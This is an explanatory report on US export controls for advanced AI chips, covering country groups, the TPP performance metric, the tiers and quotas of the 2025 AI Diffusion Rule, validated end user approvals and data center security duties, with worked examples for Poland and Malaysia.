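# Country tiers in US AI chip export rules, compared with aviation safety ratings

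## What does the United States control when it controls AI chips, and how did it group countries before 2025?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that developers run by the thousand to train and operate large AI models. A buyer's chances of getting them depend on the chip, the buyer, and to a large degree the countries where the data center is located and where the company behind it has its head office. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, openly ranked countries by placing each in one of three tiers. Four months later, the government announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 through the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which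 singles out five countries as likely places for chips to be diverted.

Other US agencies also regulate foreign companies by rating their countries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, rates how well other governments oversee their airlines, and critics have called those ratings political. The chip tiers are open to the same criticism. US export law was sorting countries into groups well before anyone applied those groups to AI.

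### Licenses, and how far they reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover civilian goods that also have military uses and are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *Part 738* of the EAR, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List within the regulations of the goods, software and technology under its licensing authority. AI chips are listed under code 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090.

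An export license permits a particular transaction. The exporter finds the item on the list, checks whether the entry requires a license for that destination and, if it does, applies to BIS before shipping. BIS may review the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. BIS can open or close a market by changing this review policy, even if the license requirement stays the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips bound for China, but sellers still needed a license.

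Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, a foundry in Taiwan makes them, and a reseller in one Asian country may sell them to a data center in another. US law can still apply to them because the EAR cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers to a new user inside the same country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product. Chip factories around the world depend on American design software and machinery, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

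Two recent penalties show that BIS applies this literally. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes both. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch produced sensors and automotive software using equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, so the products needed American licenses. In June 2026, BIS fined Bosch about $36 million for not having them. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. Applied Materials had moved assembly and testing of partly US-made equipment to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties under special restrictions. Its compliance staff reasoned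 that the work in Korea had made the machines Korean, but BIS still considered them American.

### How BIS measures a chip

A control on "powerful" chips needs a number. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

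In practice, a chip's TPP is the speed on its datasheet, which already includes the factor of 2, multiplied by the bit length. The server version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit figure gives almost the same TPP, since the chip runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Datasheets often advertise a rate twice as high, which assumes that half the entries in a matrix are zeros and can be skipped, but the BIS definition excludes that shortcut.

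The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and one H100 has more than three times that. License applicants calculate a shipment's total by adding the TPP of every chip in it, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A quota of one million TPP would therefore cover about 63 H100s.

If the rules used TPP alone, buyers could get around them by buying more of the weaker chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its performance density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. Sellers could ship a range of chips below the strictest level to China without a license if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

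### The country groups

Whether a controlled chip needs a license depends on the destination, and the EAR sort destinations into lettered groups. The current table, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, has a Group A for partners, many of them members of the international arrangements that coordinate export controls, and a Group B whose members get favorable treatment for some exports. Group D is for countries of concern, and a country can be in it on five different grounds:

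- D:1, national security
- D:2, nuclear weapons
- D:3, chemical and biological weapons
- D:4, missile technology
- D:5, a US arms embargo

Vietnam is in D:1, for example, and Saudi Arabia is in D:4. Country Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS bases D:5 on the State Department's list of embargoed countries, which prevails where the two differ. China includes Hong Kong for these purposes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Macau is listed separately and is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

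None of these groups had anything to do with AI when BIS drew them up. The first chip controls, in October 2022, hardly used them. BIS required a license for advanced chips going to China and Macau, arguing that military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance.

A year later BIS expanded the controls. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models, and open-source reports described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. From 17 November 2023 the license requirement covered every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in one of two partner groups, A:5 and A:6. Israel was exempt because it is in A:6 as well as Group D.

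The Gulf monarchies had no such protection. The March 2021 edition of *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* marks Bahrain for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, but not for national security. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were in the same position, so their missile technology listing brought them under the AI chip controls. BIS acknowledged that the added countries were in their groups because of national security, missile or embargo concerns, but said it was including them now because of the risk that chips sent there would travel on to China. It did not publish an assessment of that risk for each country. It expected little disruption, estimating that the wider license requirements would produce about 200 additional applications a year.

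### Headquarters, diversion and rented computing

The whole 2023 revision responded to concern about diversion, in which exported chips are passed on to someone who could not lawfully have received them. A rule based on destination does little to stop a Chinese company from taking delivery through a subsidiary in a country with no license requirement. BIS therefore added a headquarters test, which required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knew they were for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wrote that it was targeting firms such as a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China.

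Under the EAR, "knew" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by ignoring evidence. BIS also told chip foundries to treat an order as a warning sign if it came from a company based in a D:5 country or Macau and was for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). But corporate ownership can be hard to trace, and BIS seems to have been unsure how well the test would work. In the same document, it asked the public how to define a headquarters and whether companies could get the information they would need.

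For the most powerful data center chips, the position at the end of 2023 was this:

| Where the chips go | Buyer based elsewhere | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| Countries outside D:1, D:4 and D:5, or also in A:5 or A:6 (Germany, Israel) | No license under this rule | License required |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries (Vietnam, Saudi Arabia) | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of denial |
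| D:5 countries and Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |

The rules in the middle column already divided countries into three classes more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule, but they set no limit on quantity.

The table also omits remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. After 2023 a Chinese company needed a license to have H100s delivered to Shanghai or to its own data center in Frankfurt, but it could still rent time on H100s that a German company owned.

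That gap goes back to BIS's reply to an unnamed company that asked in October 2008 whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The chips stay in place, and only the customer's data and results move. Since the service fell outside the rules, the provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

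Under the opinion, the rules still covered any controlled software or non-public manuals that the provider sent to the customer. American providers also needed a license if they knew that their service would directly assist in making chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in a D:4 country. Training an ordinary commercial AI model did not fall under any of these exceptions. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the earlier opinion's reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it.

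That reading made sense for a law about shipments and a company concerned with things like data storage. Fifteen years later, it meant that customers could rent the most tightly controlled chips. BIS had noticed this by October 2023, when it asked cloud providers whether they could tell if a customer was developing a large AI model with military potential, and what rules might be workable. No general control followed for three years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license.

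### Rating a country instead of a shipment

A licensing officer reviewing a single application can ask what the item is, how many there are, who wants them and what for. A country group settles part of the licensing decision in advance for every company in the country. This lets exporters plan and lets the agency save its effort for doubtful cases. It can also account for national conditions that affect whether chips go missing but that a buyer's own file would reveal little about, such as whether customs officers inspect outgoing cargo or whether reselling a controlled server is a crime under local law.

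The drawback of grouping by country is that companies face license requirements for reasons they do not control. A well-run data center in Riyadh needs a license that a badly run one in Germany does not. A company cannot move its country to a better group by improving its own security, because only its government and the US government can change the grouping. A country rating is therefore also a way to put pressure on a government.

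Countries move between groups. BIS (2019) moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 through D:4. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS issued a rule in July 2026 giving the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment. The current table lists the country in Group A and no longer in Group D. The State Department took Cambodia off the arms embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed it from D:5 in February 2026. The headquarters test for AI chips therefore stopped applying to Cambodian companies abroad because of a decision about arms sales, which involved no inspection of data centers.

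Under one older provision, the United States comes closer to judging how a government behaves as an overseer. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, an account of the October 2022 measures by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a companion rule on end-use checks, in which US officials visit sites to confirm that goods are where they should be. If a foreign government prevents these checks, the United States may tighten restrictions on the companies concerned. The companies then face restrictions because of a specific failure that their government could correct by allowing the checks. Countries in groups D:4 and D:5 were not placed there by any comparable test of how well they kept track of chips.

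## How did the January 2025 rule sort countries, and how many chips could each tier buy?

BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip controls on the view that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile country's military. The AI Diffusion Rule kept those controls and added a second aim, to influence where anyone, friendly or not, could assemble the very large chip clusters that train the most capable AI models. It therefore required a license to send the strongest chips to any country, including Germany and Japan, with exceptions that were broader for some countries than for others. Chips just below the strictest level stayed under the 2023 rules.

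The 2023 rules already covered the Gulf states, Vietnam and much of Central Asia. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, understates their reach when it describes them as "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries". But CSIS is right that the January 2025 rule went further, since it also governed how many chips a country could import and where companies could install them.

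The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply, but shortly before the deadline BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

### Who was in which tier

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were members of the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

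Tier 3 was Macau plus Country Group D:5, the arms embargo list. In January 2025 that list consisted of Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The rule changed nothing for Tier 3, and BIS still presumed it would deny export license applications. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this presumption also applied to companies based there that wanted chips delivered elsewhere.

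Changes to Country Group D:5 in 2023 and 2024 had nothing to do with chips. BIS (2024) added Nicaragua in March 2024, citing among other things its training agreement for Russian forces and its vote for Russia at the United Nations in October 2022. The State Department suspended Cyprus's embargo status for a year from 1 October 2023, which effectively took it out of D:5, according to BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024). Cyprus, a member of the European Union, was still outside the group when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, so it was not placed in the same tier as China.

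Tier 2 had no list and covered all the remaining countries, roughly 150, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kenya. It included 17 of the 27 EU members and 19 of the 32 NATO members.

The rule affected Tier 2 countries differently. Saudi and Vietnamese buyers had needed a license for any quantity of these chips since 2023, and the rule now let them buy small quantities without one. Polish and Swiss buyers had needed no license, and the rule now capped how many chips they could buy.

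### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the 18. Their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Later in the same document, BIS repeated the first reason to justify its treatment of AI models but changed the second, saying that the ecosystem led to uses with "significant economic benefits".

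Only the reason about diversion concerns how well a government keeps track of chips, which inspectors could check. BIS did not publish such a check. The rule contains no scores, no minimum standard for anti-diversion measures, no findings about individual countries and no explanation of why any particular country was left off the list.

Membership in the international export control arrangements cannot have been the test for Tier 1. In BIS's November 2024 table of country groups, 29 countries besides the United States belonged to partner group A:5 and to all four arrangements the table tracks. Seventeen were in Tier 1, and the other twelve were in Tier 2: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Türkiye. Taiwan, the eighteenth Tier 1 partner, belonged to none of the four arrangements, and the table lists it in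 Group D because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Tier 1 list without it would have been hard to operate.

The rule also set out no procedure for a country to apply to move up to Tier 1. BIS promised to review the chip quantities each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it did not mention reviewing Tier 1 membership. A country that wanted to join could submit a comment by 15 May 2025, like any member of the public, or raise the matter through diplomacy. If Austria had tightened its customs checks, the rule would not have required BIS to reconsider the country's tier.

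### Buying inside Tier 1

The new worldwide license requirement had an exception that covered most buyers in Tier 1. A buyer qualified if it was located in a Tier 1 country and both it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in Tier 1 countries.

The exception required little paperwork. The seller told the buyer the chips' classification on the export list, and the buyer signed one certificate covering all later purchases. For buyers receiving 253 million TPP in total, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also filed the certificate with BIS before the first shipment. Each delivery came with a written notice that it was shipped under the exception.

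In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or to rent those companies computing power for training the largest AI models. It also promised not to supply uses that the EAR prohibit. BIS still held, as it had since 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export, but it could restrict rentals as a condition of receiving the chips. A German data center that broke its promise would have breached the terms on which it got them.

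The rule did not limit how many chips could be sold to the 18 partners, but those sales were still subject to the headquarters test. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet issued with the rule, states that "no restrictions" applied to these sales and leaves out the test. In 2023 the test applied only to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. The 2025 rule made it much wider, so a Swiss bank that wanted chips for a data center in Frankfurt also failed it and had to keep its order small or apply for a license.

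### Small orders and other exemptions

Each buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, unless a Tier 3 company owned it. That is 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this limit, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

Most of the conditions tracked how much each buyer had bought. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and first get a statement that the buyer was still within its yearly limit. It had to send BIS a copy within 30 days and give advance notice of any shipment of about 3.2 million TPP (roughly 200 H100s) or more. A buyer that used up its limit had to report that. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries.

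Chips bought in small orders did not count against the national ceiling, and BIS did not limit the number of small buyers in a country. A single buyer could collect about 5,100 H100s from 2025 through 2027, so ten unrelated companies could together bring in roughly as many as the whole national ceiling allowed. Splitting the chips among ten companies was less of a worry to BIS, which was concerned with large clusters, but chips diverted to China in small lots are no easier to trace.

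A separate exception covered private companies that design, make or store chips. Chips sent to a packaging plant in Malaysia, for example, did not count against Malaysia's quota. The plant could not use the chips to train AI models, and it had to update its records of chips received and shipped at least every six months. BIS also extended an existing exception for powerful chips not meant for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, to every country outside Tier 3.

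### Licenses and the country allocation

A Tier 2 buyer without advance approval needed a license for anything more than a small order. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the chips licensed for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, the country's total allocation for 2025 through 2027. After that, BIS would apply a policy of denial.

Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward a country's allocation, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country no longer counted. Each application had to cover a single country and include a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve quota for chips it had not yet bought. Licenses ran for one year instead of the usual four. BIS set up a public web page to show how much of its allocation each country had used.

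Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license only as many chips as Malta, which has about half a million people. BIS did not show how it arrived at 790 million. It wrote that the policy would let companies in these countries develop all but the most advanced models, and that the limit would also encourage them to seek approved status, which carried security obligations. The limit would not have encouraged this if no country ever reached it.

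Governments could as much as double their country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that they would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The White House described a broader agreement, in which governments would align their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. A company that needed more chips than its country's remaining allocation allowed could name the responsible officials in its license application, so that the US government knew whom to approach.

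The rule had a second list, below the list of Tier 1 countries, for countries that gave assurances. A country on this list would have stayed in Tier 2, with the same procedures but a larger quota. BIS published the list empty, and it was still empty in a copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) checked on 28 July 2025. By then, the government had already announced that it was dropping the rule.

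### Companies approved in advance

Companies could avoid the country allocation by becoming validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national versions. For either version, the company that owned the chips applied, and a separate operator needed its own approval. Both owner and operator took on security obligations for their buildings, networks and staff. A company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licenses.

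Universal approval was open to companies based in Tier 1. With one approval, a company could build data centers in any country outside Tier 3, provided that it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days. Instead of a fixed quota, the company had to observe limits on how it spread its own computing power around the world:

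- It could place no more than 25 percent of its total outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1.
- If it was an American company, it could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The total included chips belonging to parent companies and subsidiaries. A company that put the full 7 percent in each of three Tier 2 countries could put only 4 percent in all the other Tier 2 countries combined. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the sort of companies BIS had in mind. A French or Japanese cloud company could also apply, and did not have to keep half of its chips in its home country.

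National approval was open to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3, but it covered one country at a time. Each approved company had its own ceiling in that country. The ceiling started at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026. It then rose by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 (5.064 billion TPP) at the beginning of 2027.

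BIS explained how it chose these figures, but not how it chose the country allocation. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models in each period, then set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that level. Even a national company with perfect security would therefore have stayed about a year behind the leading American developers.

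The rule contradicts itself on who could get national approval. Under its main provision on validated end users, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government beforehand, but under the guidelines in a supplement, a company is eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between the two countries. If the stricter wording applied, every Tier 2 company would have had to wait for its government to reach a deal with Washington, however good the company's security was.

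Chips bought under national or universal approval did not count against the host country's allocation. BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of a company that first buys chips under licenses, which count against the country's allocation, and then receives national approval. From that point, the company has its own allocation.

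### A worked example: Poland

Until the rule, a Polish company could import as many H100s as it could pay for. Under the rule, Polish buyers without advance approval would have shared the country allocation:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The same allocation would have covered fewer of these chips, about 21,900, with the same total computing power. Because the ceiling was fixed in TPP over three years, it would have shrunk relative to the growing clusters elsewhere. With government assurances, Poland could have bought up to twice as many of either chip.

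Suppose an American cloud company with universal approval owns computing power equal to one million H100s. It must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and may place up to 250,000 outside Tier 1. Up to 70,000 of those can go to Poland, 40 percent more than the country's entire allocation of 49,900, which Poland can still license separately. Three companies of that size could have put 210,000 H100s there.

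| Route | Ceiling | In H100s | Used up Poland's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Licenses | 790 million TPP for the country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Licenses, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,800 | Yes |
| National approval | 5.064 billion TPP per company by 2027 | 320,000 | No |
| Universal approval | 7 percent of the company's own total | 70,000 for a company with a million | No |

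The White House predicted that the 7 percent share would "likely" amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. To place even 200,000 H100s in one country, a company would have had to own the equivalent of nearly three million, so the prediction was realistic only for the very largest cloud companies, or for the size they expected to reach. A company with fewer than about 713,000 could not have placed as many chips in one country as Poland's own allocation allowed. But the share had no end date, and the number of chips it allowed grew with every data center the company built at home.

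The rule therefore limited how many chips unapproved companies could own in Poland, but set no fixed limit on the country's total. American and other Tier 1 companies could own many more chips there and rent them to Polish customers. The White House stated this preference openly in its fact sheet, saying it wanted to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". A Polish company could compete in its home market through national approval, and by 2027 its ceiling would have been higher than the share of most foreign rivals. It would have needed a separate approval for each additional country, and perhaps its government's signature.

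### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. BIS required a license to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developer had published them. Limits on chips would achieve little if anyone could buy a trained model's weights and take them abroad. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model without its developer's safeguards, and copying them takes no special equipment.

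If H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is realistic for a big training run, a Tier 2 country's full allocation of 49,900 would need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The 1,700 chips of a small order would need almost five years. A Tier 2 country could therefore just about have reached the 10²⁶ threshold by putting its entire allocation into one cluster. The leading developers were planning clusters many times larger at the time.

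BIS presumed it would deny licenses to send model weights to recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could receive weights without a license anywhere outside Tier 3 if they stored them under prescribed security conditions. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, which included nearly all advanced chips. A Polish company that trained such a model on its own licensed H100s would have needed an American license to give the weights to another Polish company.

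Companies with universal or national approval also needed permission from BIS to train models of this size outside Tier 1, or to rent out capacity for such training to companies based outside it. Without permission, they could still run finished models for customers and adapt an existing model, using up to a quarter of the operations in its original training. The American cloud company could therefore have used its 70,000 chips near Warsaw to run models for customers across Poland, but would have needed permission to train the next leading model there.

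BIS did not restrict published model weights. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any unpublished model that was less capable than the best published one, since no one would have a reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer anywhere, including in China, released a stronger open model.

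## What security conditions did a data center abroad have to meet?

To become a validated end user under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company had to accept many security duties. BIS built on a data center program it had started about three months earlier, before there were tiers or quotas.

### The 2024 program

By 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was granting validated end user status to factories in China, and it later extended the program to India. In 2024 the approved sites included Samsung's and SK hynix's memory chip plants in China and a General Electric technology center in Bangalore. On 30 September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced that data centers could apply too. The rule took effect on 2 October, when it appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal.

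Data centers were eligible in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except the D:5 countries. A Saudi or Vietnamese operator could therefore apply but not a Chinese one, although most of the companies already on the list were in China.

License requirements had made it harder to build data centers with US technology in many countries, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway to Export*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the Data Center Validated End User program would reduce the number of individual licenses while ensuring high standards of physical and computer security, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS expected only about ten applications.

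A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed each applicant's safeguards, customers, business ties and record of obeying US export controls. It also considered the host country's own export controls and whether the host government had given assurances that the technology would be safe. The company's government had to approach the Departments of Commerce and State to give these assurances, so even before the tiers, approval did not depend on the company alone.

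BIS set the conditions case by case. Examples in the Federal Register notice include barring people who worked for organizations on the Entity List and capping the computing power supplied to countries of concern. An approval letter could therefore restrict rentals that the general rules did not.

### The duties in the AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule replaced most of this case-by-case approach with a standard list, supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR. Its 19 numbered paragraphs include the limits on where companies could place chips and train the largest models. The other paragraphs set duties covering a wide range of risks at a data center.

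Several conditions were meant to stop chips from going missing. A company could not pass the chips to anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to anyone working for a party on the Entity List. It had to plan secure deliveries with the chip supplier, track who held the chips at every stage, count them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also had to dispose of old chips in a verifiable way, since a discarded chip that still works can be resold. Companies with universal approval had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

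Twice a year, companies had to report on the chips at each of their sites. Read literally, the paragraph on these reports requires the number of installed chips only for sites in Tier 1. This is presumably a mistake, because the risk BIS described was greatest outside Tier 1. Another part of the rule required an inventory from every approved data center.

The ownership checks were meant to keep hostile governments from gaining influence over a data center. BIS borrowed the test from the rules for American defense contractors that handle classified information. The test covered the company's finances, its managers' connections and any past unauthorized transfers of technology. Companies had to report shareholdings and loans from Macau or D:5 countries, with a narrow exception for very small stakes in companies listed on Tier 1 stock exchanges. They could not have ties, including joint research,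 to the foreign military and military intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict.

Suppliers could also create a way in through hidden access to equipment or control over its updates. A company had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from firms based in Macau or D:5 countries, and on equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk, such as Huawei's. It also had to follow US limits on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, even if it was a non-American company not otherwise subject to them.

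The rules on customers were less strict. Companies had to carry out "end user due diligence", but the supplement did not say how to identify a customer or trace its owners. They also had to make sure nobody used the chips for weapons programs, for military or intelligence bodies from D:5 countries, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. The supplement expressly allowed companies to rent out chips for running trained AI models, unless the United States restricted such rentals at home. An approved data center could have rented chips to an ordinary Chinese retailer for that purpose.

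The 2024 program required every approved data center to list its customers in its reports and describe how they used the computing power. The 2025 rule no longer required the description, and it required the list only from companies with national approval. An American cloud company with universal approval did not have to name its customers in these reports, but a Malaysian competitor did.

Companies had to keep records for five years, tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement, and let US officials audit their records and buildings. Companies that broke the terms could lose their approval in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse them further licenses.

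### Three duties with a later deadline

Companies had until 15 January 2026, a year after publication, to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. These paragraphs contained most of the safeguards against intruders, hackers and disloyal staff.

Paragraph 14 required a data center's buildings and computer systems to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level at which the US government approves commercial cloud services for its unclassified data. FedRAMP High involves about 400 controls, and BIS named nine that companies had to meet in any case, including round-the-clock guards and attempted break-ins to test the building. Every year, compliance had to be confirmed by an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognized and that had already certified a provider at this level.

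The same paragraph applied parts of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. It banned windows around the servers and required either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system around the site with a 15-minute response. Companies also needed ways to detect hardware tampering and prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Paragraph 15 covered attacks on AI systems, especially the theft of model weights. Companies had to follow the National Security Agency's advice on running AI systems securely and keep logs of their use. They had to store the weights of the largest unpublished models on machines that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to copy the whole model within six months, the company could allow access only through a narrow interface built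 for a specific purpose, such as answering users' questions.

For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, that works out as:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

Nearly any home internet connection is faster than this limit, and a popular chatbot sends out more text than it would have allowed. Commercial models already answer users through narrow interfaces, so the limit would have mattered more for the connections that engineers use to copy files or make backups.

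Paragraph 18 required companies to vet everyone who could enter the data center unescorted or use its systems. It barred unescorted access for people on US sanctions lists and for anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for private companies from those places needed extra checks. Companies also had to run a program to detect employees who might steal data or let others in.

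Applicants for approval in 2025 only had to certify that they would meet the requirements in these three paragraphs by January 2026. BIS could therefore have approved a company and let tens of thousands of chips arrive before any outside assessor had checked the site. But requiring full compliance from the first day would have favored companies that already had FedRAMP approval.

### From application to inspection

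Suppose that in the spring of 2025 a Malaysian company plans a data center in Johor with 60,000 H100s. That is more than Malaysia's whole allocation of 49,900, so the company applies for national approval. On the stricter reading of the rule, Malaysia's government must first reach an arrangement with the United States.

The company applies to BIS and describes its owners, sites, network, security plans and suppliers. It explains why it needs each controlled item and how much computing power each use will take. It also names current and likely customers, and signs a statement agreeing to visits by US officials.

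The data center must also show how it can verify that the chips have not left Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests measuring how quickly the chips respond to a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so if the server receives a chip's reply within that time of sending its request, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. In Johor, a reply that quick would prove that the chips were not in China, but they could still be in Singapore.

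The committee of government departments then reviewed the application. The 30-day target for universal applications did not apply to national ones. BIS could also add requirements for a national applicant based on the risks of its location, but it had ruled out adding any for universal applicants. The committee could ask for a site visit before it decided, so the first inspection might happen before any chips arrived.

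If the application succeeds, BIS sends an approval letter and adds the company to a public list, so sellers know they can ship to it. The company can have its head office listed and keep the data center's address private. Before the first delivery, the seller gets the company's certificate that it will use the chips as agreed.

If the chips arrive in September 2025, the company's first report is due on 15 January 2026, or perhaps 1 February, because two parts of the rule give different deadlines. By 15 January the company must also comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, and from then on it needs an outside assessor's confirmation every year.

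The rule allowed US officials to visit at any time after approval but set no schedule. They might compare the serial numbers in the server hall with the company's inventory, or ask about a customer on its list. The company had agreed to such visits in advance, but Malaysia's government could still obstruct them. The frequency of inspections would have depended on how many officials BIS could send, and the annual assessment would have been the only regular outside check.

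### What the conditions cost, and the case for them

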